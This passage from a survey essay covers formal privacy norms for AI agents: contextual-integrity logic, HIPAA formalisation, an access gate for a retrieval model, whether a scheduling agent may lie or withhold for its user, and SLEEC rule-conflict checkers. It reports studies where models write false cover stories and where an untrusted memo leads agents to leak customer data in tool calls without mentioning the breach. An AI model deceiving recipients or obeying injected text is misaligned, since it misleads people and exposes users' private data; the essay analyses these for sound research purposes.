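employment (negative):  employer(p2, q) ∧ diagnosis(m, q) → once consents(q, p2)
```

The agent may send a patient's diagnosis to someone who treats her, for the purpose of treatment. It may send the diagnosis to someone who acts for her employer only if she has consented at some point.

| Recipient | Medical norm | Employment norm | Agent may send? |
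|---|---|---|---|
| clinic nurse | satisfied | satisfied | yes |
| employer, no consent | not satisfied | not satisfied | no |
| employer, with consent | not satisfied | satisfied | no |
| treating nurse who is also the patient's manager, no consent | satisfied | not satisfied | no |

The third row probably shows a mistake in the code. The patient has agreed to let her employer know, but her consent only lifts a prohibition, and no positive norm allows the message. The designers need another positive norm, such as "the agent may send information to anyone the subject has chosen to tell". They should also replace `once` with a condition that she has not withdrawn her consent since giving it.

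In the last row the two norms conflict, as might happen when a hospital employee becomes a patient on her own ward. This scheme gives one answer because negative norms always take precedence, whereas two ASP rules that block each other would give two answer sets. The answer may be wrong, since the nurse needs the diagnosis to do her job. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish the roles a person holds from the role in which she is currently active. If the norms refer only to active roles, the nurse receives the diagnosis while she is on duty. But the agent can't prevent her from still knowing it when she next acts as manager.

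The general formula also does not require the agent to serve the user, so an agent that never sends a message satisfies it. A designer who wants the agent to answer the clinic has to add a duty to answer, and this duty, like others, may conflict with a negative norm.

Norms about the future require two notions of compliance. Sending a message *weakly* complies if it meets all the present requirements, including those about the past. It *strongly* complies if some way of continuing also meets all the future requirements. Suppose the agent may tell an emergency doctor about the patient's medication as long as it eventually informs the patient's husband, but another norm forbids it to tell him anything about her health. Telling the doctor weakly complies, because the duty to inform the husband is not yet due. It doesn't strongly comply, because the agent can't fulfil that duty without breaking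 the other norm. Barth and colleagues reduce questions of compliance to standard decision procedures for temporal logic. Strong compliance shows only that the agent could meet its later duties, so someone still has to check that it does.

### Privacy statutes in logic

DeYoung and colleagues tested the approach on two US laws: HIPAA, which covers health information, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial information. They believe they were the first to completely formalise the parts of these laws about transmitting information. The formalisations fill about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations. They left out sections that make only abstract demands, such as developing standards to keep customer records secure.

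Most of the clauses can be classed as positive or negative norms. HIPAA has a positive norm that lets a health-care provider disclose health information for treatment, and a negative norm that requires the patient's authorisation before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes. DeYoung and colleagues found that giving negative norms precedence matched the intent of both laws.

An exception to a negative norm offers another way to satisfy it. For example, the therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment without authorisation. An exception to a positive norm adds a condition. A provider may report suspected domestic violence, for instance, but has to inform the victim of the report.

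Under one GLBA clause, a company that receives a customer's data from a bank may pass it on to another company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it to that company directly. The definition of a lawful disclosure, `maysend`, therefore refers to itself, and DeYoung and colleagues give this a precise meaning using fixed points, a standard way to define a relation recursively. The clause would also make a good rule for an intermediary agent that forwards what a colleague told it.

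Even when a clause has been formalised, a computer may not be able to tell whether someone has followed it. The treatment norm depends on the *purpose* of a disclosure. Another HIPAA clause lets a hospital report a death to the police if it *suspects* criminal conduct. Without that condition, the hospital could give the police information about anyone who had died. The logic can represent purposes and beliefs, but Datta and colleagues call both subjective because a computer can't establish them mechanically from the records. In the nurse's case, the agent has only her word that she is preparing an appointment.

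DeYoung and colleagues estimate that 12 of the 15 GLBA clauses and 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses need little or no auditing for each message, which leaves almost half of the HIPAA clauses needing more. For these cases, Datta and colleagues describe an algorithm called `reduce`, which treats each statement in a log as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the policy as it can and outputs the remaining conditions, some of which human auditors have to judge. This is workable for a hospital that wants to find and punish violations, but it helps the patient much less, because the recipient already has her diagnosis by the time an auditor looks at the log.

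A model of HIPAA in answer set programming uses a law's clauses to generate possible stories. Dabral, Tosch and Martens (2022), in *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies with Narrative Generation via Answer Set Programming*, describe each clause R by the disclosures it covers, its exceptions, its requirements and the later duties it imposes. In the notation of the earlier programs, their scheme is:

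```
permits(R) :- category(R), not exception(R), requirement(R), obligation(R).
forbids(R) :- category(R), not exception(R), not requirement(R).
forbids(R) :- category(R), not exception(R), not obligation(R).
```

A clause neither permits nor forbids a disclosure if it doesn't cover that disclosure or if an exception applies. A planning program then combines the clauses with actions such as visiting a doctor or leaving a job, and a solver looks for sequences of events in which a chosen outcome occurs.

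One of their questions, close to the patient's, is when Bob's employer can obtain his health information. The program finds a way that is permitted under a HIPAA clause on disclosures to employers, which applies to matters such as work-related illness. It also finds that if Bob leaves his job before the employer asks, the doctor may not disclose the information. A patient could learn more from such a story than from the text of the clause. The paper demonstrates the tool on three questions but doesn't test whether it improves anyone's understanding.

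HIPAA mainly regulates health-care providers, health plans and the clearing houses that process their data. The scheduling agent, which a patient runs to manage her own diary, is generally none of these, so even a perfect model of HIPAA would not determine what it should do. Its designers need norms from another source.

### Where the norms come from

Laws are public and have gone through a political process, which gives them some authority. But they leave many information flows unregulated and sometimes permit what people find intrusive. For example, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu write that photographing someone on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

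Surveys can cover everyday situations that no law mentions. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues put 1,400 questions about flows of information in education to more than 450 people, who could answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". If enough of them approved a flow, the system turned it into a rule in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. The central predicate contains the context and the five parameters:

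`allowed(Context, Sender, Recipient, Subject, Attribute, Principle)`

One rule lets a professor tell a student her own grade if she asks for it. A query about whether Steve, a professor, may give Bob, a student, his own grade returns "true", but the query returns "false" if the recipient is Alice, another student. The system can also use a theorem prover to check the rules before anyone relies on them. For example, the prover could check whether the rules ever let a professor send a student's grade to another student who is not a teaching assistant, and produce an example if they do.

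The method depends on how much agreement counts as enough, and a high threshold doesn't make a norm fair. Suppose most employees at a firm think the employer should know who has HIV. The system would turn this view into a rule, and the few people it harms would have had little influence on the result. Nissenbaum, whom Shvartzshnaider and Duddu quote, warns that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". A popular preference can also be too restrictive. Physicians in the United States must report certain diseases. Some patients may resent this, but the reports protect other people.

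Nissenbaum contributed to the survey work, and her theory has a procedure for such cases. When a new practice breaks an established norm, one asks who gains and who loses from it, then how it affects values such as justice and democracy, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the context. The practice may be legitimate even though it breaks the old norm. These questions are sensible, but answering them takes argument, and people will often disagree. Nobody has turned the procedure into a program. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) report progress on deriving norms from a context's purpose, but say more work is needed on how contexts form and get their purposes.

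The user is the third possible source of privacy rules. An agent could ask her whom she wants to tell, or infer it from her past choices. This works well for her own diagnosis, since her employer has no general claim to it, but badly for information about other people, because a manager's preference does not settle what his agent may say about a sick colleague. A reasonable code could let the user decide about information that concerns only her, within legal limits, and use outside norms for everything else.

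Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that research on language models mostly skips these questions. They reviewed nine works that use contextual integrity, including several tests of whether models leak information, and compared them with four tenets of the theory:

| Tenet | Works that follow it |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows conform with the norms of a social context | 0 of 9 |
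| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 of 9 |
| An ethical assessment tests whether the norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

Most of the works use the five parameters but measure something else, such as whether a model revealed "sensitive" data or shared more than a task required. They treat laws or survey answers as the correct norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that rephrasing the question or reordering the possible answers can change a model's judgment of an information flow, and that none of the works fully controls for these effects.

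The criticism is fair when applied to claims that a system "preserves contextual integrity". It is a weaker objection to the systems themselves, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu partly concede when they say that the earlier work isn't obsolete. The scheduling agent can't convene a panel of experts before it answers the employer, so people have to assess the norms beforehand and revise them later, while the agent applies the version it has. In the logical systems of Barth, DeYoung and their colleagues, people likewise supply the norms and the logic applies them.

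### A gate in front of a language model

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) apply this division of labour to a language model that retrieves an organisation's documents. A program they call the gate stands between the model and the documents. People write the policy, and the gate passes on only the documents that the requester may see, so the model never receives the others and can't disclose them.

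For each document, the gate checks three things:

1. The requester is acting in a context where her role counts. A doctor who makes a request in an administrative context doesn't get a doctor's access.
2. The document's access list includes that role.
3. If the document is about a person, the requester has a recorded relationship with that person. A nurse can therefore read her own patients' records but not every record that nurses may read.

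The gate blocks a request if any check fails. It doesn't process the request's wording, so nobody can get an exception by arguing for one. This also means that a doctor in an emergency can't get the record of another doctor's patient by explaining why she needs it. Someone would first have to change the recorded relationships.

The test used 105 synthetic documents and 24 requesters, which gives 2,520 possible flows. With labels written by a person, the gate made the intended decision every time. This confirms that the program works as specified, but does not show whether the policy is good. Thornton and colleagues then had six language models from Anthropic and OpenAI write the labels, in seven configurations. Each label contained a sensitivity level, such as "clinical" or "financial", and the access list.

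| Compared with the human labels | Best configuration | Worst configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity level | 86% | 78% |
| Same access list | 80% | 23% |
| Flows wrongly allowed | 9 | 64 |
| Flows wrongly refused | 26 | 100 |
| Decisions that changed when the model labelled the documents five times | 13 | 124 |

The models were much better at describing a document than at deciding who should have it. The configuration that assigned sensitivity levels best also produced the worst access lists. It wrongly allowed the fewest flows but refused the most, so an agent that relied on it would protect patients' records but often deny them to staff who needed them. Taking a majority vote over five labellings did not reliably help.

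The low scores for access lists are unsurprising, because a document about a patient's treatment does not contain the clinic's decision about whether billing staff may read it, so a model has to guess. One expert wrote the correct labels, and another might have disagreed with some of them. The scores therefore show that a model can't recover a policy nobody has given it, but they are weaker evidence about how well it would apply a written one. The missing policy explains the changes between labellings less well, because the models received identical input each time.

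A separate test on 214 flows from HIPAA court cases avoids the problem of a hidden policy, since the law is public. The most accurate configuration agreed with the courts in 87.8% of cases, making about 26 errors, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Twenty cases are too few for a precise error rate, and a stronger model might do better. Still, the result shows that a configuration can score well overall and perform poorly on the cases that matter most for privacy.

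Privacy Conductor's design needs to change for the scheduling agent, because it gives the model exactly the permissions of the person making the request. If the patient asks her agent to handle her mail, she is the requester, and the gate gives the model her whole diary, including the diagnosis. When the employer then writes to ask where she is, the gate does not control the reply, because it governs only which documents reach the model. The designers could instead have the agent answer each correspondent in a separate session, with access only to what that correspondent may know.

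They would also have to split the diary entry, because the gate's labels apply to whole documents and Tuesday's entry contains both the appointment time and the diagnosis. With a single label, the employer's session would receive both or neither.

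## What an agent may withhold or misstate for its user

Even if the privacy norms bar the employer from having the diagnosis, the scheduling agent still has to reply. Ganascia asked whether artificial agents may lie and whether they must tell all they know. These are separate questions, because an agent can keep a secret without saying anything false.

### Lying, withholding and half-truths

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, define the options in a logic with three operators. B_a σ means that agent a believes σ, I_a σ that a intends σ, and C_ab σ that a communicates σ to b. Slightly shortened, their definitions are:

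| Act | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ | a tells b something a believes false, intending b to believe it |
| Withholding | ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ | a believes σ but doesn't tell b, intending b not to believe it |
| Half-truth | C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ | a tells b something a believes true, intending b to infer something a believes false |

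All three depend on what the speaker believes and intends, not on the facts or the result. Deception, by contrast, occurs only if the act causes the listener to believe something false. If the agent invents a training course and the employer doesn't believe it, the agent has lied without deceiving anyone.

A rule against lying forbids only the first row. An agent that withholds σ doesn't communicate it, and an agent that tells a half-truth believes what it says, so neither is lying. Either may still leave the listener with a false belief, so the rule permits some deception. In an example from Sakama and colleagues, John truthfully tells Mary that he has a permanent job but not that the company is nearly bankrupt. He hopes she will infer that his income is stable and marry him.

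A rule against withholding information would forbid much more than lying. Someone who lies about σ believes ¬σ, doesn't communicate it, and intends the listener not to believe it, so every lie also withholds the truth, as does every half-truth. An agent that may never withhold anything therefore can't lie or tell half-truths, but it also can't keep a diagnosis confidential.

Language models also make statements that fit none of these definitions. For example, the diary may show only that Tuesday at ten is blocked, but the agent writes that the patient is with a client. The agent believes neither that this is true nor that it is false. Sakama and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling such statements bullshit, and a rule against lying also permits them.

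They advise a speaker who could achieve the same aim in several ways to prefer half-truths, then withholding, then bullshit, and to lie only as a last resort. This order values literal truth too highly. Telling the employer that the patient is "across town, near our client's office", so that the employer imagines a client visit, seems worse than saying only "unavailable", because the half-truth misinforms the employer while withholding only leaves the employer uninformed.

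### Five replies to the employer

| Reply | Kind of act | Cost to the patient | Cost to the employer | Effect on trust in agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the diagnosis | full disclosure | she loses control of it and may face discrimination | none | users stop giving agents private facts |
| "a medical appointment" | true, withholds the diagnosis | reveals that it concerns her health | very little | very little |
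| "unavailable" | true, withholds the reason | may sound evasive | can't judge whether the absence could move | very little |
| "I can't give the reason" | open refusal | may suggest a secret | can't judge whether the absence could move | small, since the employer knows that something is missing |
| "a training course" | lie | she must keep up the story, and may face discipline | plans on a false basis | large if the employer finds out |

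How wrong it is to withhold information depends on who is asking. Sakama and colleagues adopt the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that withholding information is wrong when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. The clinic nurse can reasonably expect the diagnosis, so "unavailable" would be a bad answer to her. Sakama and colleagues' logic cannot express such obligations, so a designer would have to add deontic operators like those used for the intensive-care robots.

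A refusal can also reveal what it is meant to protect. Suppose the patient is away twenty times a year: twelve for work meetings, six for private errands and two for hospital visits. If the agent explains every absence except the hospital visits, an employer who notices the pattern can identify each visit from the refusal. If it says "a private appointment" for all eight private absences, then as far as the employer can tell, any one of them has a 2 in 8 chance of being a hospital visit. If it says "unavailable" for all twenty, the chance drops to 2 in 20.

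A reply therefore hides a fact only if the agent would also give the same reply in enough cases where the fact is different. The drawback is that the employer no longer hears about ordinary client meetings. The agent also has to start this practice early, because if it explains absences for months and then stops on the day of the first hospital visit, the change will draw attention to the visit.

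### A test of cover stories

Some researchers think agents should invent a reason. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, write replies for users in 792 invented situations. Each model was tested with four different instructions: ignore privacy, leave the private fact out, describe it in vaguer but true terms, or replace it with a specific false one. Another model played the recipient and sent two follow-up messages, and a further model then tried to guess the private fact from the whole conversation.

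In the averages below, leakage counts an exact guess as 1 and a guess of the right category as 0.5. Usefulness combines ratings of whether the user achieved her goal and whether the recipient got what they needed.

| Instruction | Leakage | Usefulness | Sounds natural (out of 5) | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore privacy | 0.294 | 0.952 | 4.41 | 6.2 points |
| Leave it out | 0.165 | 0.824 | 3.64 | 8.3 points |
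| Vaguer terms | 0.237 | 0.806 | 3.41 | 11.8 points |
| False substitute | 0.216 | 0.938 | 4.35 | 3.9 points |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that false substitutes offer the best balance between preventing leaks and being useful, because evasive replies invite questions and the answers leak more. However, leaving the fact out leaked the least, even after the follow-up messages. False substitutes rank first only because they were rated more useful, and the model that rated usefulness did not receive the true facts, so it could count a landlord as satisfied with an invented salary.

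The comparison is also unfair to honest discretion. The instruction to leave the fact out banned phrases such as "I'd rather not say", so nobody tested an open refusal. In one sample conversation, a partner asks about a colleague's disciplinary case and the model responds with news about the office coffee machines, which sounds less natural than almost any lie would.

### May the agent lie for her?

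Applied to the patient, the argument of Xiao and colleagues for false substitutes is roughly this:

1. She has a right to decide who learns her diagnosis.
2. The employer needs to know when she is away, but not why.
3. "A training course" gives the employer everything needed to cover her work.
4. Truthful replies reveal more or invite questions.
5. So the agent may say that she is on a course.

The first premise is strong, but it shows only that the employer has no claim to be told the diagnosis. Someone can have a claim not to be misled without being entitled to an answer. A stranger who asks your salary has no right to know it, but you may still wrong him by giving a false figure that he then relies on. Constant would reply that some people lose even the claim not to be misled, as the murderer at the door does, but an employer who asks an intrusive question has hardly done anything that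 serious.

The second premise is usually true, but not for a crane operator whose treatment makes her drowsy. Xiao and colleagues exclude safety-critical cases, and medical and legal cases where the recipient needs the true value. The third premise is the weakest. An employer who believes the user took a course may ask what she learned, count it towards a qualification or send a colleague to the next one. The fourth depends on the agent's habits, because people will ask few questions about "unavailable" if the agent always says it.

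Xiao and colleagues deny that their method is deceptive, comparing it to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session. But that statement is true, so the comparison supports using vaguer terms, not false ones. In their other example, a tenant fleeing domestic violence lies to her landlord by saying she is moving for work, and few people would blame her.

The argument against letting agents lie starts from the people who receive their messages:

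1. People rely on an agent's messages only if they expect them to be true.
2. If agents lie to protect their users, recipients can't tell which messages are cover stories.
3. They will then also doubt the true messages, which harms honest users.
4. Agents can usually protect users by withholding.
5. So agents should not lie for their users.

Hunter (2015), in *On Keeping Secrets*, supports the second premise with a case in which an agent hides information from its own user. He imagines that Winston Churchill knows of a coming air raid on Coventry but must not warn the town, and that his phone's assistant doesn't tell him that his mother is there. Hiding this might be right in that case, but Hunter argues that a general rule allowing people to build such agents would do harm, because users couldn't tell a well-meaning agent from a malicious one. In a later paper, *Information Hiding*, he adds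 that people could use their own agents to deceive others in ways that are hard to detect. The patient's employer would be in a similar position, since an invented course could also hide a theft.

Xiao and colleagues reply that leaving facts out and using vaguer terms raise the same worry about trust, yet have not undermined communication. But those methods add no false statements, so they are poor evidence about the effect of lies. Xiao and colleagues also point out that without the agent's help, the user might have to invent a story herself. She might, but a person who lies takes a risk and usually feels some discomfort, which limits how often she does it. An agent can send false explanations for thousands of users with almost no effort. The third premise remains a prediction, since none of these papers measures whether trust falls.

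The fourth premise fails in some dangerous cases. Suppose the user is at her sister's house, and a violent former partner asks the agent whether she is at several other addresses. The agent truthfully says no each time. If he then asks about the sister's house and the agent refuses to answer, he will know she is there. A lie seems justified here, for the reason Constant gave.

For ordinary questions like the employer's, the case against lying is stronger, because withholding works and the harm at stake is limited. A sensible code would forbid false statements by default and allow narrow exceptions, written by people in advance, for threats to someone's safety. In other hard cases, the agent could refer the question to the user, who can decide what to say. She could still deceive people through the agent by entering "training course" in her diary. The agent would then pass on something it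 believes, so a rule against lying by agents only partly protects the employer.

### Disclosures that nobody needed

Rules about cover stories matter less if an agent reveals the secret anyway. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) studied 2,533 agents, running on three OpenAI models, over 25 simulated days on an imitation of a social network for AI agents. Each agent had an invented owner with about 97 private attributes. Replies revealed some of this information 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had done so, and 1.6% of the time otherwise.

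The researchers call this social contagion. Some of the difference probably comes from the topic, because more than 16% of messages in the introductions forum revealed something, compared with under 2% in technical forums. Two revealing replies in a row may just mean that the thread is about personal matters.

In a second experiment, seven models from OpenAI and Google each ran 1,000 times, alone on a frozen copy of the network. Half of the runs included an instruction not to disclose private information. The instruction cut GPT-5's revealing messages from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. Priyanshu and colleagues call their figures an upper bound, since they relied on a model to detect violations. Many of the disclosures were mild, such as a name or an employer.

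An agent can also disclose facts in a tool call, the structured request it sends to another program. The user may see only a short summary of it. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked five DeepSeek and Claude models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. The models could see the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation but were not supposed to pass them on. In most sessions, an untrusted memo claimed that the task required these facts. The share of sessions with a disclosure depended on the privacy rule in the instructions:

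| Privacy rule in the instructions | Sessions with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| none | 20 of 30 |
| share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| do not send these four facts | 14 of 30 |
| the same ban, which also overrides any memo | 8 of 30 |

Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing in 12 sessions, while the three Claude models did so in 8 of 18. These numbers are too small to rank the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 5 of 24, but ten of its sessions produced no readable tool call and counted as having no disclosure. Dong and colleagues recorded the proposed calls without sending them, so the study measures what the models tried to send. When the DeepSeek models disclosed something, their accompanying text never mentioned making an exception to the rule, so someone who checked only the text would have missed the exception.

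### Training models to be discreet

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained six small models to consider, before answering, whether each private fact is appropriate to share. They used about 700 synthetic examples, each listing facts that the task requires and facts that the agent should not share. A correctly formatted answer earned this reward:

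reward = (share of required facts included) − (share of restricted facts included)

These are the results for three of the models on the test examples, before and after training:

| Model | No restricted facts | All required facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

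Discretion improved a lot, usually without making the answers less complete. But the best model left out a required fact or included a restricted one in more than a quarter of the examples. Newer and larger models might do better.

However, an agent that shares everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that shares nothing. The program also checks only for keywords, so a reply to the employer would earn the full reward of 1 even if it added an invented training course to the required facts, or mentioned the oncology ward without naming the illness. The training therefore teaches a kind of discretion but does not reward honesty.

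### Discretion written as rules

In ASP, a designer could choose between two constraints on what the agent says:

```
:- say(P, F), believed_false(F).
:- say(P, F), not believed(F).
```

The upper rule forbids lies. The lower rule requires a basis for every statement, so it also forbids the agent from inventing a client meeting to explain a blocked diary entry. Neither rule forbids half-truths. A rule against them would require the agent to predict what the employer will infer from a true statement, and a short list of facts isn't enough for that.

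The rule for withholding should not mention the secret:

```
say(P, unavailable(T)) :- asks(P, T), away(T), not cleared(P, T).
```

Anyone without clearance to know the reason for an absence gets the same reply. If the designer added `medical(T)` as a condition, the reply would again reveal the hospital visits. Checking one situation at a time would miss this mistake, because each answer set would contain only a harmless "unavailable". To find it, someone has to compare the replies for different diary entries.

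The experiments suggest that the rules must also apply to every field of a tool call and to whole conversations, since a few vague answers can together identify an illness. Dong and colleagues recommend a check outside the model that compares each field with the purpose and destination of the call before anything leaves the system. An instruction in the prompt is still worth including, but its effect varied too much between models to rely on it alone.

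An agent can withhold a reason without becoming much less helpful, because people who ask for a reason often need something else. "She is unavailable from ten to twelve but could meet at two" solves the employer's scheduling problem without explaining the absence. The conflict is harder to avoid when the recipient needs part of the secret. The agent could say that the crane operator should not operate machinery on Tuesday afternoon. This protects her colleagues without naming the illness, but it reveals something about her health, so the agent should have her consent or a legal duty to say it.

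## Checking a set of rules for conflicts and gaps

A lawyer might write the rule that the crane operator's agent must keep her health private, while a safety engineer writes the rule that it must warn her colleagues. Each rule is reasonable, but the agent cannot fully obey both. When dozens of rules come from different people, nobody is likely to find every conflict by reading through them, so researchers have built programs that search for conflicts.

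Many of these programs work on SLEEC rules, which state social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements in the form "when ... then ... unless ...". A common example, which Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, take from Townsend and colleagues, is about a care robot. When the user asks it to open the curtains, the robot should open them, unless she is undressed. In that case it should leave them closed and tell her why. But if she is highly distressed, it should open them after all. Leaving out the explanation to the user, the rule is:

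```
when OpenRequest then OpenCurtains
  unless undressed then not OpenCurtains
  unless highlyDistressed then OpenCurtains
```

Capitalized names refer to events, which happen at a particular moment. The other names refer to measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. A SLEEC rule consists of a default rule and its exceptions, and can set deadlines.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues explain in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) that when several exceptions hold, the outermost one, here the last in the list, takes precedence. The robot therefore opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. If an exception has no response of its own, the rule doesn't apply. A bare `unless undressed` would remove the robot's duty to open the curtains but still allow it to open them, which is probably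 not what the rule's writer intended.

### Five kinds of defect

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that looks for five kinds of defect:

| Defect | Meaning | Two rules with this defect |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering a rule always leads to a violation | "When the user asks, open the curtains within a minute." "When the user asks, keep the curtains closed for a minute." |
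| Situational conflict | Triggering a rule leads to a violation in some situations | "When the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within two minutes." "When the user falls and does not agree to a call, do not call for four minutes." |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not allow any new behaviour | "When the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within two minutes." "When the smoke alarm sounds, call for help within five minutes." |
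| Excessive restriction | The rules prevent something the agent is supposed to do, such as handing an undressed user her clothes | "When the user is undressed, keep the curtains closed." "When the curtains are closed, hand nothing over, because the light is poor." |
| Insufficiency | The agent can obey every rule and still allow something people wanted to prevent, such as passers-by seeing the user undressed | "When a dressed user asks for light, open the curtains." "When the user asks for darkness, close the curtains." |

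The insufficient rules fail if the user asks for light and then undresses, because neither rule requires the robot to close the curtains. A vacuous conflict is easy to miss because the rules contradict each other only when someone triggers them. If nobody asks the robot to open the curtains, it obeys both rules in the top row.

The smoke-alarm conflict comes from ALMI, an assistive robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook and calls for help in an emergency. Suppose the user falls at 10:00 and does not agree to a call, so the robot may not call anyone before 10:04. The smoke alarm sounds at 10:01, so the robot must call by 10:03. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot can call from 10:01.

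The shorter ban works, but it protects the user's refusal for less time. From 10:01, no rule stops the robot from calling an ambulance she has refused, even if there is no smoke. Giving the smoke rule priority would have kept the full four-minute ban for falls without smoke. The shorter ban also works only if the robot acts promptly. Suppose the alarm sounds at 10:00 and the robot waits. If the user falls at 10:01:30 and refuses a call, the ban lasts until 10:02:30, which is after the smoke rule's deadline of 10:02.

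### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

One method translates SLEEC rules into a process algebra, a language that describes which sequences of events a system may perform. An event called "tock" marks each unit of time. The model checker FDR then explores the possible sequences for two rules at a time to detect conflicts and redundancies. When it finds a conflict, it prints a sequence of events that leads to it.

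Because FDR compares pairs, it can miss a conflict that involves three rules:

```
when Fall then CallCarer within 2 minutes
when CallCarer then StartVideo within 1 minute
when Fall and wantsPrivacy then not StartVideo within 5 minutes
```

The robot can obey any two of these rules. Without the top rule, for example, it could obey the other two by never calling the carer after a fall. But it cannot obey all three when a user who wants privacy falls, because it has to call the carer within two minutes and start the video a minute later, when the ban still has at least two minutes left.

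LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic and uses a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for a situation in which all the formulas are true. To test whether the rules are insufficient, people add a "concern", such as the user being undressed while the curtains are open. If the checker finds a sequence of events in which the concern arises and nobody breaks a rule, the rules are insufficient. To test whether the rules are too restrictive, people add something the agent must be able to do. If no sequence that follows the rules allows it, the tool uses the proof of this to show which rules are responsible.

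This method found that ALMI could never call for help for an unconscious user, because the robot may call only if the user agrees and an unconscious person can't agree. Calinescu and colleagues therefore require consent only from responsive users, so the robot also needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and listening for an answer. LEGOS-SLEEC could find this fault only because somebody had stated that the robot should help unresponsive people. It cannot report a harm that nobody has entered as a concern or a purpose that nobody has written down.

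### Tests with people who write rules

In a preliminary study, Kolyakov and colleagues worked with eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and a psychologist. The group wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 40 defects in them, about one for every six rules. Defects are therefore common even when specialists write the rules. The count does not show how many of the defects would have harmed anyone.

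The participants had trouble with the tool's output, which gave the value of every measure at each moment. In two case studies, the conflict reports listed 15 and 21 measures, of which people used between one and three. Kolyakov and colleagues shortened the reports and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four resolved defects faster with it. Average time fell by 43% for situational conflicts and 52% for insufficiency, although the new version also had automatic completion, which saved typing. A list of possibly relevant rules helped people when it had three entries, but a list of nine was little better than reading the whole code.

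FDR's output is even harder for a lawyer to use, since it may consist of a fall, an emergency level and a series of tocks. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) give this output to a language model, along with the rules and a description of the system. The model explains the conflict in ordinary English and suggests two repairs.

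Two small groups of specialists in law, ethics and psychology tried to fix four faulty rules within 25 minutes. Both groups fixed two by hand and all four with the language model, which took one group 12.5 minutes and the other the full 25. The average time per repair was 63% lower with the model. Both groups used the model first, so practice should have favoured the manual task, though they may have been tired by then. Participants also reported that some of the model's suggestions had incorrect syntax.

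A faster repair may still be a bad one. In one of Kleijwegt and colleagues' examples, one rule requires a call for help after every fall and another forbids a call if the emergency level is low. Deleting either rule removes the conflict, but which one is deleted determines whether someone with a minor injury gets help she may not want. People who accept a repair from a language model are therefore also accepting an answer to an ethical question, and they may not notice if they trust the model's explanation.

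### Is "unless" ambiguous?

Assadi and Inverardi object to chains of "unless" because logicians often read "A unless B" as "A or B". With two exceptions, there are then two ways to write the curtain rule:

- The curtains are open, or the user is undressed, or she is highly distressed.
- The curtains are open or the user is undressed, and the curtains are open or she is highly distressed.

If the user is undressed and calm, keeping the curtains closed satisfies the upper formula but violates the lower one. If she is undressed and highly distressed, keeping them closed satisfies both formulas. The rule was supposed to make the robot open them in that case, so neither formula captures the intended order of the exceptions.

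Assadi and Inverardi replace "unless" with a sequence of tests. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. Otherwise, it checks whether she is highly distressed, and opens them if she is or leaves them closed if she is not. This example is clear, but their general recipe is not. It turns "when A then B unless C then D" into "if A then B, else if C then D". If A is the user's request, the robot would open the curtains as soon as she asked, without testing whether she was undressed. The curtain example avoids this only because it first tests whether she is dressed, which is the opposite of the exception.

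The objection applies more to everyday English and to the "or" reading than to SLEEC rules as Calinescu and colleagues define them, because in those rules the outermost exception always takes precedence. A lawyer who hasn't learned this convention could still misread a long rule, so it might be useful for a tool to show both versions.

### Degrees of dress and distress

Assadi and Inverardi also think that true and false are too crude for words such as "undressed" and "highly distressed". They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In their example, the user gives each type of clothing a value: 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.8 for a nightgown or robe, 1 for a dress and 0.1 for a hat or socks. She counts as dressed if the values of the clothes she is wearing add up to at least 0.8. Only the highest value within each type counts, so a second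 T-shirt adds nothing.

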